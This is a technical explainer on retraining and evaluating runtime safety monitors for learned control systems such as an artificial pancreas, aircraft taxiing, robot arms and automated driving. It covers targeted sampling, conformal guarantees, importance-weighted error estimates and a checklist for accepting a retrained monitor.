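The medical case is an artificial pancreas, with a simulator that models a patient's glucose and insulin. A state is unsafe if blood glucose could fall to 3.9 millimoles per litre or less within the time limit, so a missed failure is a missed warning of low blood sugar. Targeted retraining reduced missed warnings from about 21 to 5 per 10,000 states, while random retraining barely changed them. But the simulation kept the insulin dose at a fixed background rate and drew the starting levels uniformly, so these figures don't measure how often the monitor would miss a warning for a real patient.

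Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, repeated the comparison on six systems, adding a pendulum on a cart. Targeted retraining raised average accuracy from 99.68% to 99.82%, removing more than 40% of the errors, while random retraining left accuracy about the same. The three-way comparison used only one run per system, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

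In the 2021 paper's water tank example, dReal took about four minutes to label 100 states, or 2.4 seconds each, while the monitor took about two milliseconds to make a prediction and decide whether to trust it. Screening candidates by uncertainty therefore saves a lot of time here, unlike with FusionMonitor.

The paper also shows that unsuitable training settings can exaggerate the advantage of targeted over random sampling. The researchers also tested Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one. With one training method, adding random states for the water tanks reduced accuracy from 97.5% to 91.9%, while adding targeted states raised it to 99.2%. The training settings were unsuitable for the enlarged random dataset. After the researchers tuned them again, random retraining reached 98.6%, which closed most of the gap.

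### When the monitor sees only part of the system

All these monitors could read the system's complete state, which is rarely possible in practice. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) gave its monitors only noisy measurements. The helicopter monitor, for example, received the altitude but none of the other 27 variables.

The researchers compared two monitor designs on six systems. The end-to-end monitor predicts directly from recent measurements, while the two-step monitor first estimates the full state and predicts from that. Each started with 50,000 training examples. In one round of active learning, the researchers drew 50,000 more, labelled the ones the monitor flagged as doubtful and retrained it.

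The average share of rejected predictions fell from 11% to 8% for the end-to-end monitor and from 9% to 6% for the two-step monitor. Accuracy changed little and sometimes fell. The table shows wrong predictions per 10,000 test cases for five of the systems, with missed failures in brackets.

| | End-to-end, before | End-to-end, after | Two-step, before | Two-step, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pendulum** | 322 (155) | 306 (166) | 157 (91) | 125 (69) |
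| **Coupled oscillators** | 81 (30) | 90 (46) | 32 (17) | 31 (19) |
| **Water tanks** | 89 (20) | 107 (45) | 107 (56) | 93 (49) |
| **Enzyme reactions** | 112 (66) | 121 (90) | 76 (52) | 73 (40) |
| **Helicopter** | 34 (19) | 14 (5) | 16 (8) | 21 (17) |

In four of these five systems, the end-to-end monitor missed more failures after retraining. The doubt test still flagged most of the missed failures, including all 45 for the water tanks. But a developer looking only at the falling rejection rate would not have noticed that the underlying predictions had become less reliable for detecting danger.

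The paper reports that the end-to-end pendulum monitor's accuracy rose from 96.27% to 99.47%, but the error counts imply that it stayed near 97%.

Missing information may explain why active learning helped less here than in the earlier studies. The pendulum monitor received a single noisy measurement of energy, and many combinations of angle and speed have the same energy. If some of these combinations lead to a fall and others don't, retraining can't remove the resulting errors, and a search for uncertain predictions will keep selecting these cases.

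### What happens to the conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction can also guarantee how often the monitor's output includes the true label. The monitor outputs the set of labels whose p-values are above a chosen error rate. This set can contain one label, both or neither. If the error rate is 5%, the set will contain the true label 95% of the time.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which Cairoli and colleagues' 2023 tutorial defines as every ordering being equally likely. A new case's strangeness score is then equally likely to land at any rank among the calibration scores, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. Active learning breaks this assumption because it fills the calibration set with doubtful cases, which tend to have high scores, while the cases the monitor is used on still come from the original mix.

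Bortolussi and colleagues wrote in both versions of their study that active learning preserves the guarantee because it adds new states to the training and calibration sets in the same way. This keeps the two sets alike, but the guarantee depends on the calibration set resembling the cases that arise in use. Cairoli and colleagues acknowledge in the study of partial observability that the guarantee is lost.

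Measured coverage, the share of prediction sets that contained the true label, was usually close to the 95% target before active learning and mostly between 97% and 98% afterwards. Cairoli and colleagues attribute the rise to better predictions on difficult cases.

That can't be the main reason coverage rose for the coupled oscillators. Coverage went from 95.63% to 98.31%, but the two-step monitor's accuracy hardly changed, from 99.68% to 99.69%. Before active learning, 95.63% of the sets contained exactly one label. The rest must have been empty, since a set with both labels always contains the true one. Adding difficult cases to the calibration set raised the p-values, so fewer sets were empty and coverage rose.

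The change was in the safe direction here, but it might not be elsewhere. If a system in use encounters more difficult cases than the calibration set contains, coverage could fall below 95% without the original tests showing any problem. Developers can restore the guarantee by drawing a new random calibration set after the last round and keeping all targeted cases out of it. The training set can still include any number of targeted cases.

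Successive frames of a drive aren't exchangeable, because each one resembles the last. Cairoli and colleagues found that coverage stayed close to the target on such sequences, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### An aircraft on a runway

The aircraft case involves a full flight simulator and TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing plane near the centre of the runway. A neural network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the wing, and a controller uses that estimate to steer.

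In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) built a monitor that decides when to switch from TaxiNet to manual control. They used VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with AI components, and the X-Plane flight simulator. The scenarios varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the plane's starting position and heading. The plane had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there.

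A written rule labels each moment of a run by skipping five time steps and checking the next ten. The moment counts as safe if the plane meets the requirement in at least eight of those ten steps, so a brief lapse doesn't count as a failure. The monitor makes an error when it predicts this label incorrectly. The researchers trained the monitor, a decision tree, on 500 simulated runs and weighted the errors so that it would give more false alarms but miss fewer dangerous situations.

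The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It warned mainly on clear afternoons, when the plane's own shadow caused errors in TaxiNet. But in the researchers' simulations with the monitor switched on, the plane still left the runway in many runs. These failures happened near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where long black skid marks covered the centreline.

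Retraining on the same inputs could not have fixed this, because the monitor's data did not indicate where the skid marks were. The researchers added that information and a memory of ten time steps, then trained a new monitor. It issued a warning after ten steps on the skid marks. Manual control then brought the plane back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended.

The researchers found this blind spot by running the monitor and examining its failures, not by searching automatically for monitor errors. They don't report error rates for the two monitors or a comparison with random selection. The case is good evidence for testing a monitor as part of the whole system, but it doesn't show that targeted sampling finds blind spots sooner. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, later studied how to refine a monitor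 using examples of its errors, but they tested this on driving.

Developers can sometimes fix the monitored system instead of retraining the monitor. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used VerifAI to find TaxiNet's problem with shadows. Retraining TaxiNet on images from the affected times and weather removed the problem, so a monitor for the new version would not need to warn about it.

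### A robot arm that supplies its own data

Some monitors get their retraining data from the running system rather than by searching for new tests. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) includes a robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. A second learned function, the barrier certificate, is supposed to separate safe states from unsafe ones. The monitor checks the arm's movements for statistical evidence that the certificate no longer holds.

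An alarm stops the arm and locks its joints. In 180 runs with a fault, the arm left its permitted workspace 83 times without this stop and 19 times with it. There were no alarms in runs without a fault. Engineers can also use the recorded movements to update the certificate.

The fall from 83 to 19 shows the value of stopping, not of retraining. A robot that stops at every alarm also records little about what would have happened next, whereas a simulator can let the failure play out and label it. The earlier robot-arm study by Jadhav and colleagues gives better evidence on retraining because it compared updated monitors with an unchanged one on the same recorded runs.

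### When a person supplies the labels

A monitor for an image classifier has no simulator to determine the right answer. *Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a stream of images and a person who labels the ones the monitor flags. The classifier can at first recognize only about half the types of object in the stream. A missed failure is an image that the classifier gets wrong without a warning from the monitor, typically because it shows an unfamiliar type of object.

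The monitor examines the activations in one of the classifier's last layers. For each known class, it groups the activations of the training images into clusters. A new image's distance from a cluster with centre $c$ and radius $r$ is

$$d = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the image's position along dimension $i$. The monitor uses the nearest cluster of the class that the classifier predicted, and it warns if the distance exceeds a threshold, initially 1.

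The person's label determines what happens next. If the image belongs to a new class, the researchers save it until they have enough examples to retrain the classifier and rebuild the monitor. If the classifier was right, the warning was a false alarm. When false alarms push the monitor's precision below 90%, the threshold $d^*$ rises:

$$d^* \leftarrow d^* + (d - d^*)\,\frac{s^*}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the number of labelled examples of that class so far, and $s^*$ is the number needed to learn a new class. For example, if the threshold is 1, $s^*$ is 300 and $s$ is 600, a false alarm on an image at distance 1.5 raises the threshold to 1.25. A single odd image can move the threshold less as the number of examples grows.

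Kueffner and colleagues compared this monitor with one that flagged images at random and another that flagged them when the classifier's certainty was below 90%. Each could request labels for at most 5% of the images, or 10% for the handwritten letters and digits. The table shows the average precision over five runs, with the largest number of classes learned in brackets.

| | Random | Low certainty | Distance |
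|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits (10 classes)** | 48% (6) | 71% (10) | 81% (10) |
| **Clothing (10 classes)** | 50% (8) | 70% (10) | 74% (9) |
| **Small photographs (10 classes)** | 41% (10) | 53% (10) | 75% (10) |
| **Traffic signs (43 classes)** | 29% (25) | 75% (34) | 67% (37) |
| **Handwritten letters and digits (47 classes)** | 39% (47) | 69% (47) | 81% (42) |

Targeting wasted far fewer of the person's labels than random flagging did. With the distance monitor, 67% to 81% of the flagged images were real mistakes, compared with 29% to 50% at random. It also learned many more types of traffic sign.

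But higher precision did not always mean that more classes were learned. On handwritten letters and digits, the system learned all 47 classes with random flagging but only 42 with the distance monitor. One reason may be that the distance monitor requests fewer labels as it adapts, so the system gets fewer examples of the classes it hasn't yet learned. In the driving studies, targeted searches similarly found more failures but not clearly more kinds of failure.

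Retraining on the flagged images also produced weaker classifiers than training on all the images from the start. Accuracy was 97% instead of 99% on handwritten digits, and 54% instead of 79% on the small photographs. Kueffner and colleagues use the retrained classifier only to help the monitor and leave the original classifier in place.

The experiments assume that the person is always available and right. Kueffner and colleagues note that in some fields, such as medical imaging, nobody may be able to give a definite answer. A simulator also labels every run, including those in which the monitor raised no alarm, whereas a person sees only the images that the monitor flags. The person never sees a misclassified image that looks familiar to the monitor, so the monitor can't learn from the failures it missed. Developers would have to send the person a random sample of unflagged images to find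 those failures.

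## Estimating how often the monitor will fail in use

Targeted sampling collects runs in which the monitor is likely to be wrong, so the share of errors among those runs is usually higher than it would be in everyday driving. Suppose a monitor misses a failure in 1% of runs in ordinary traffic, which makes up 90% of driving, and in 20% of runs in dense traffic, which makes up the other 10%. Its true miss rate per run is

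$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

A test that divides its runs evenly between the two kinds of traffic would give an estimate of 10.5%. EvoEye's hard set is more extreme, because it contains only crashes that the initial monitor missed. Similarly, the conformal guarantee fails after active learning because the calibration cases no longer resemble the cases in use.

The bias can also make a monitor look better than it is. If developers retrain this monitor until it misses only 0.5% in dense traffic, and then test it only there, they will measure a miss rate of 0.5%. The true rate across all traffic would be 0.95%, because most of the remaining misses would be in ordinary traffic.

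### Weighting the results

Developers can correct for the choice of scenarios by giving each run a weight, which is the frequency of its scenario in use divided by its frequency in the test. This is called importance sampling. For $n$ runs, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,e_i$$

Here $p$ is the frequency in use, $q$ is the frequency in the test, and $e_i$ is 1 if the monitor was wrong in run $i$ and 0 if it was right. In the evenly divided test, an ordinary run has a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and a dense-traffic run has a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. With 500 runs of each kind, the monitor would miss about 5 failures in ordinary traffic and 100 in dense traffic. The weighted result is (5 × 1.8 + 100 × 0.2) / 1,000, which is 2.9% again.

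The correction works on average, but the estimate from a single test can still be far off if a few runs have very large weights. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 runs.

| Ordinary runs | Dense-traffic runs | Plain average | Weighted average | Standard error of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.50 points |
| 691 | 309 | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.41 points |
| 500 | 500 | 10.5% | 2.9% | 0.44 points |
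| 10 | 990 | 19.8% | 2.9% | 2.83 points |

In the last row, each of the ten ordinary runs has a weight of 90. About nine times in ten, the monitor makes no mistake in those ten runs and the estimate is about 2%. A single miss raises it to about 11%. The estimate is correct on average but almost never close to the true rate of 2.9%.

The second row shows the best split. It follows Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of runs proportional to its frequency in use times the standard deviation of its results. Those standard deviations are unknown before testing, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies an approximate version to language models.

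The best split needs about a third fewer runs than the first row to reach the same precision. The reduction is larger when failures are more concentrated. If the monitor missed only 0.01% in ordinary traffic, the best split would need about 85% fewer runs.

How often each scenario occurs can be hard to estimate in a space with many parameters. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests applying the optimal sampling rule to a few broad groups of inputs instead, but leaves testing this to future work. For a monitor, the groups might be types of manoeuvre at different traffic densities. The weights are then easy to calculate if the tester samples scenarios within each group in proportion to how often they occur in use.

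EvoEye samples with known probabilities, so developers could calculate weights for its runs. But a neighbourhood takes up at most about one part in 100 million of the highway space, so a draw inside it is far more likely than under uniform sampling and gets a weight near zero. In the earlier example, about 9 of the 50 draws were local. These could help show where the monitor fails, but the estimate of how often it fails would depend almost entirely on the other 41.

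The version of the sampler that limits the chance of a local draw to 85% has the useful side effect of limiting the weight of any run in an estimate for the uniform distribution. Each draw has at least a 15% chance of being uniform, so no weight can exceed 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7.

No choice of weights can correct for runs that the monitor has memorized in training.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses test cases one at a time, using the results so far, to estimate an error rate with fewer labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a plain average of the chosen cases is biased, and corrects the bias with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2021. Random sampling is also unbiased, so active testing is better only if it chooses cases that make the estimate less variable.

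Suppose developers have a pool of $N$ scenarios, drawn as in use, and can afford to simulate $M$ of them. If $\ell_m$ is the monitor's error on the scenario chosen at step $m$, and $r_m$ is how many times as likely that choice was as under random sampling from the remaining scenarios, the estimate is

$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m\,\ell_m, \qquad V_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r_m}\right)$$

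If every remaining scenario is equally likely to be picked, each weight $V_m$ is 1 and the result is a plain average. With 1,000 scenarios and a budget of 100, the first scenario picked has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under uniform random sampling, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. Unlike ordinary importance weights, these weights also account for the tester never picking the same scenario twice.

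*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers would ideally choose scenarios in proportion to the size of the error. The errors aren't known until the scenarios are labelled, so testers use a second model to predict them. They also draw a small share of scenarios uniformly at random. Otherwise, a scenario that the second model wrongly predicted to be safe could have an enormous weight if it were picked. With a 10% uniform share, no weight can exceed 10.

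Developers could train the second model on the mistakes of earlier monitors. *ProEval* (2026) compares its method, which finds failures and estimates performance together, with a similar approach that trains simple models on the evaluation results of 11 AI models. A new monitor may have different weaknesses from its predecessors, so the second model may predict its mistakes poorly. With LURE, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

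Another approach, active surrogate estimation, uses the second model to predict the errors on all the untested scenarios. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) lists this among the unbiased methods, but Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that any mistake in the second model carries over into the estimate. This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor because, if the second model has no data from a blind spot, it will probably predict low errors there, and the estimated failure rate will be too low.

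Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use cheap predictions more safely. They calculate a predicted error $\tilde\ell$ for every case in the pool and use it to adjust the LURE estimate:

$$\hat R_\lambda = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m\Big(\ell_m - \lambda\big(\tilde\ell_m - \tilde R\big)\Big)$$

$\tilde R$ is the average predicted error over the whole pool, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the chosen cases have higher predicted error than average, the formula lowers the estimate. For a fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor.

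The benefit depends on how strongly the unadjusted estimate and the adjustment are correlated. With the best $\lambda$, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8, but only 9% when it is 0.3. If both vary by similar amounts, setting $\lambda$ to 1 reduces the variance only when the correlation is above 0.5. Setting it to 0.5 is more cautious and reduces the variance when the correlation is above 0.25.

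In tests on tabular data and image classification, this method estimated error rates more accurately than earlier methods. Its confidence intervals also reached their target coverage with substantially fewer labels. A fast simulator could supply the predictions for a driving monitor, but the two simulators that Sorokin and colleagues compared rarely agreed on failures, so the correlation might be low.

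Before relying on these methods, developers could try them on several hundred recorded runs that are already labelled. They would estimate the error rate from small samples of these runs and compare the estimates with the actual rate across all of them. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) uses a similar design to compare active testing with random sampling, with 100 repetitions at each budget from 1 to 100 labels.

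### A fresh test sample

The simplest alternative, which needs no weights, is to draw new scenarios in the proportions expected in use, keep them out of training and count the monitor's errors. By the earlier waiting-time formula, if the true error rate is 1%, 299 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one error. A developer who sees no errors in 299 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

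A test that allows no errors will reject many good monitors. A monitor with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a mistake, and even one with a rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. Developers can allow some errors if they plan a longer test:

| Errors allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| **0** | 299 |
| **1** | 473 |
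| **2** | 628 |
| **3** | 773 |

Testers have to choose the row before the test starts. If they plan 299 runs, see one error and then extend the test to 473, they give the monitor two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

The runs must also be independent, so neither the frames of one run nor repeats of one scenario count as separate tests.

To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of crashes, developers need 299 crashes with no misses, however many safe runs they have. In EvoEye's highway test, a quarter of the runs ended in a crash, so this would take about 1,200 runs, or 67 hours of simulation. If only one run in 10,000 ended in a crash, as might happen with a realistic mix of scenarios, it would take about three million runs. Importance sampling is most useful when crashes are this rare, because developers can simulate crash-prone scenarios more often and weight the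 results to correct for it.

### What counts as typical driving

Sampling a scenario's parameters uniformly doesn't reproduce the mix of situations found on the road. If the gap between two cars varies from 5 to 50 metres, uniform sampling makes a gap of 5 to 10 metres as common as one of 30 to 35 metres. Real drivers may leave the shorter gap much less often. Parameters also tend to be correlated on the road, since gaps usually grow with speed, but EvoEye's sampler draws each one independently. A fresh uniform sample therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the monitor's error rate over the scenario space, which may be very different from its error rate on the road.

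Developers need recorded traffic to estimate how often each kind of situation occurs. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, did this for a network that detects vehicles in camera images. They sorted road images into ten groups by weather, location, time of day and image quality, and excluded two groups in which the detector was unreliable. For each of the other eight, they multiplied the detector's rate of hazardous misses by that group's share of the dataset. These products added up to a rate of 0.23.

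Next, they assumed the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. At 40 kilometres per hour and ten images per second, the car travels 1.1 metres per image, so about 0.22% of images would show a new stopped vehicle. Multiplying the two rates gives about 5 hazardous misses per 10,000 images. They then assumed that every such miss leads to a crash, although their tracking software would lose a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses.

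Each assumption in this calculation is easy to check or replace. If a city has more night driving than the dataset, developers can change the weights without collecting new images. The result can be sensitive to these weights. In the earlier example, the monitor's miss rate rises from 2.9% to 3.9% if dense traffic makes up 15% of driving instead of 10%.

A dataset's mix of conditions reflects where and when people collected it, so it may differ from the mix the monitor will encounter in use. Reweighting the test results can't account for a situation that the test left out, even if developers know exactly how common it is.

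### When to stop retraining

Torfah and colleagues followed their work on the aircraft monitor with a method, published in 2022, that learns a monitor from its mistakes and uses a conformance test to decide when to stop. A conformance test checks whether a monitor's warnings match what happens in new runs. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, tested a variation of the method in four steps:

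1. Simulate runs and label each short stretch by whether a collision follows a set time later.
2. Train a decision tree on the labelled stretches.
3. Simulate new runs with the monitor switched on, and collect the stretches where it missed a collision or gave a false alarm.
4. Add these counterexamples to the training data and retrain, until the monitor is good enough or stops improving.

EvoEye's sampler uses the monitor's errors to choose scenarios, whereas Cluitmans used them to choose training examples. The new runs in step 3 always came from the same random scenario generator. The monitor's average error on those runs was therefore a fair estimate of its error on that generator's mix of scenarios, as long as Cluitmans measured it before adding any of the runs to the training data.

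Cluitmans simulated a car driving near a parked one, in 50 rounds of 2,000 new runs each. The monitor predicted collisions one second ahead from the distance to the parked car, the closing speed and the steering angle. When it raised an alarm, the car braked. In one set of scenarios, where the cars started at random positions in their lanes, the share of runs with a collision fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds.

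The results were worse when the car had to pull out from behind the parked one. Collisions stayed rare, but in some later rounds the monitor raised an alarm in almost every run. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting and suggests that the early monitors may have been better overall. A stopping rule based only on collisions would have accepted a monitor that hardly let the car drive, so the rule also needs a limit on alarms.

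False alarms are hard to count while the monitor controls the brakes. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, the alarm may have been needless or may have prevented a crash. Cluitmans couldn't replay the same run without the monitor because braking changed the sequence of random numbers the simulator used. Cluitmans therefore reported the share of runs with any alarm instead. Developers can avoid this problem by recording the warnings without acting on them, as in EvoEye. They can measure the effect of braking in a separate test.

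Repeating a conformance test after every round also makes it more likely that an inadequate monitor will pass by luck. A monitor with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a 299-run test without an error. If developers test ten such monitors, each on new runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they could allow 0.5% per test, which raises the requirement to 528 runs without an error. They would need fewer runs if they used a smaller test to decide when to stop and saved one large sample for the final version.

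A stopping rule can instead depend on how much the monitor still has to learn. *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (Junges, Seshia and Torfah, 2025) extended active learning to systems whose state the monitor can only partly observe. Skurka and colleagues (2026) took this further with the learned Markov models mentioned earlier, which describe a system as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

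The method learns a range for each transition probability. The range narrows for transitions that appear often in the data and stays wide for rare ones. The monitor uses these ranges to calculate the lowest and highest risk consistent with the data. For example, if a plane is approaching a runway with vehicles on it, the risk of a collision might be between 10% and 50%. The monitor uses the higher figure, which makes it more cautious when data is scarce.

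After each round, the researchers calculate the average gap between the two risks on a set of test sequences. If the gap is below a chosen limit, learning stops. Otherwise, they simulate more runs near the sequences with the widest gaps, so the sampling targets uncertainty rather than error.

The benefit of targeted learning varied. In one version of a test with two robots, it produced as good a monitor as untargeted learning after exploring about two-thirds as many states. In a small airport model, it made little difference. Using a range for each probability instead of a single estimate helped more consistently. In another test with robots, a monitor with single estimates underestimated the risk in almost half the sequences, while the one with ranges almost never did.

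The method worked poorly on larger systems. In an airport model with 10,760 states, every monitor in the comparison was far from the best possible one, and a run on an even larger model didn't finish within 12 hours. The researchers prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but the proof assumes that the model includes all the relevant states. When they left some variables out of a model of a board game, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. A range can therefore be narrow even when the model is wrong.

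### Exact search for misclassifications

Sampling can show that errors are rare, but it can't rule them out. The exact check in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* can rule them out if developers have a complete probabilistic model of the system. The monitor in that study is a small automaton, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as readings arrive.

One example is a car whose sensor can recognise a dry road but can't tell ice from having slid off the road. In the model, the chance that the car is off the road is 10% after the readings "dry, icy" and 59% after "dry, icy, icy". If the monitor must warn whenever this chance is above 25%, then over three readings it can warn correctly by waiting for two icy readings in a row.

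For larger models, the researchers turn the search for a misclassified sequence into a planning problem and solve it with a program called PAYNT. The search covers all sequences up to a given length, and any misclassified sequence it finds goes into the next round of learning. In one case, it covered about 10²² sequences in six seconds.

The researchers also trained monitors using only randomly sampled sequences, with up to 100,000 in each check. In 6 of 38 test problems, the resulting monitor still missed alarms. This is consistent with sampling statistics, because finding no errors in 100,000 independent runs would show only that the error rate is below about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. Whether any remaining errors matter depends on how bad the resulting crashes would be.

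The exact search becomes slow as sequences get longer. Checking the three-state icy-road model took less than a second for sequences of up to 10 readings, but about 21 minutes for up to 25. At EvoEye's 20 frames per second, 25 readings cover only 1.25 seconds. The researchers prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Exact search is therefore better suited to a small, well-understood part of a system, such as the rule that decides when to switch to a back-up controller.

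### What the monitor adds to the vehicle

A monitor can have a low error rate and still do little for safety if its warnings come too late or the vehicle responds badly. Guerin and colleagues therefore measure the effect on the whole system. Let $S$ be a score for safety and $M$ a score for how well the vehicle does its job. With bars for averages over the test cases, their three measures are

$$\text{safety gain} = \overline{S_{\text{with}}} - \overline{S_{\text{without}}}$$

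$$\text{residual hazard} = \overline{S_{\text{perfect}}} - \overline{S_{\text{with}}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \overline{M_{\text{without}}} - \overline{M_{\text{with}}}$$

"With" and "without" refer to the monitor, and "perfect" refers to a system with error-free perception. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard without the monitor.

Guerin and colleagues tried these measures in a CARLA scenario where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They degraded the camera images in 12 ways, such as adding smoke or glare, over 53 simulations. The monitor stopped the car when it found low contrast or a detected object that had appeared suddenly.

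| Judged by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors in detecting pedestrians** | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| **Accidents and time spent driving** | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor handled about three-quarters of the hazard with little downside by the first standard, but by the second it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. The simulation exaggerated the loss of driving time because the car never started again after an alarm. Even so, the comparison shows that a count of detection errors can be misleading.

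False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another of their tests, a monitor checked emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejected a good site, the drone might have no other safe option and have to parachute down wherever it was. Similarly, a false alarm could make a car brake hard and be hit from behind, so a road test should count such crashes against the monitor.

Salvi and colleagues used the same measures to compare five monitors on about 2,300 road images. A neural network removed about 85% of the hazard from missed vehicles, but its availability cost was 0.77. Their own monitor had an availability cost of only 0.03, but its safety gain was zero. The comparison is rough because the images contained only about a dozen hazardous errors. The total hazard should also be the same for every monitor, since they were all applied to the same detector, but the published figures add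 up to totals between 0.0038 and 0.0057.

### From simulation to the road

A large simulated test gives a precise estimate of how often the monitor fails in the simulator, but the rate on the road may differ. Real cameras, tyres and drivers behave in ways that a simulator doesn't reproduce, and more simulated runs won't reveal these differences.

*Testing in Sim and Real* describes a way to look for failures that don't appear in simulation. The researchers first sample failures in simulation and learn the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then run real tests only on the safe side of that boundary, using a Gaussian process to choose each test so that the tests are spread across the region. Developers of a monitor could similarly take scenarios that it handled well in simulation and test them on a closed track, where a mistake would reveal a blind spot that the simulation had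 missed.

These real tests are also targeted, so their average isn't a failure rate for all driving. To estimate that rate, developers could adapt the method of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, using the simulator for the cheap predictions. Suppose a monitor is wrong in 4% of 1,000 simulated scenarios, and developers repeat 100 of them on a track, chosen at random. If the monitor was wrong in 5% of those 100 in simulation but is wrong in 8% on the track, the adjusted estimate with $\lambda = 1$ is

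$$8\% - (5\% - 4\%) = 7\%$$

The track results correct for the simulator understating how often the monitor fails, and the simulated results help adjust the estimate if the scenarios tested on the track are slightly harder than average. With only 100 track tests, the estimate would still have a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. Some crashes are too dangerous to stage even with dummy vehicles, so some scenarios will have only simulated results.

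The warning threshold may also need to change on the road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers can't derive such thresholds from a formal specification alone, and recommends systematic tests around known failures and safety boundaries. Those tests show how early the monitor's risk score rises before a failure. But developers need data from ordinary driving to measure the false alarm rate, which they can collect by running the monitor in real vehicles and having it record its warnings without acting on them.

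### A checklist for accepting a retrained monitor

1. Define a missed failure and a false alarm, and list the roads and conditions that the test covers.
2. Fix the monitor, its threshold, the number of test runs and the number of errors allowed before testing.
3. Draw new scenarios in the proportions expected in use, or weight the results to match, and never train on these runs.
4. Report missed failures as a share of crashes and per run, and report false alarms per hour of driving, all with confidence intervals.
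5. Compare the old and new monitors on known blind spots and on crashes that the old one caught, using runs that neither trained on.
6. Test the whole vehicle with the monitor on and off, and count crashes caused by needless braking.
7. Repeat some tests on a real vehicle, including scenarios that the monitor handled well in simulation.
8. Test again whenever the driving system, the threshold or the area of use changes.
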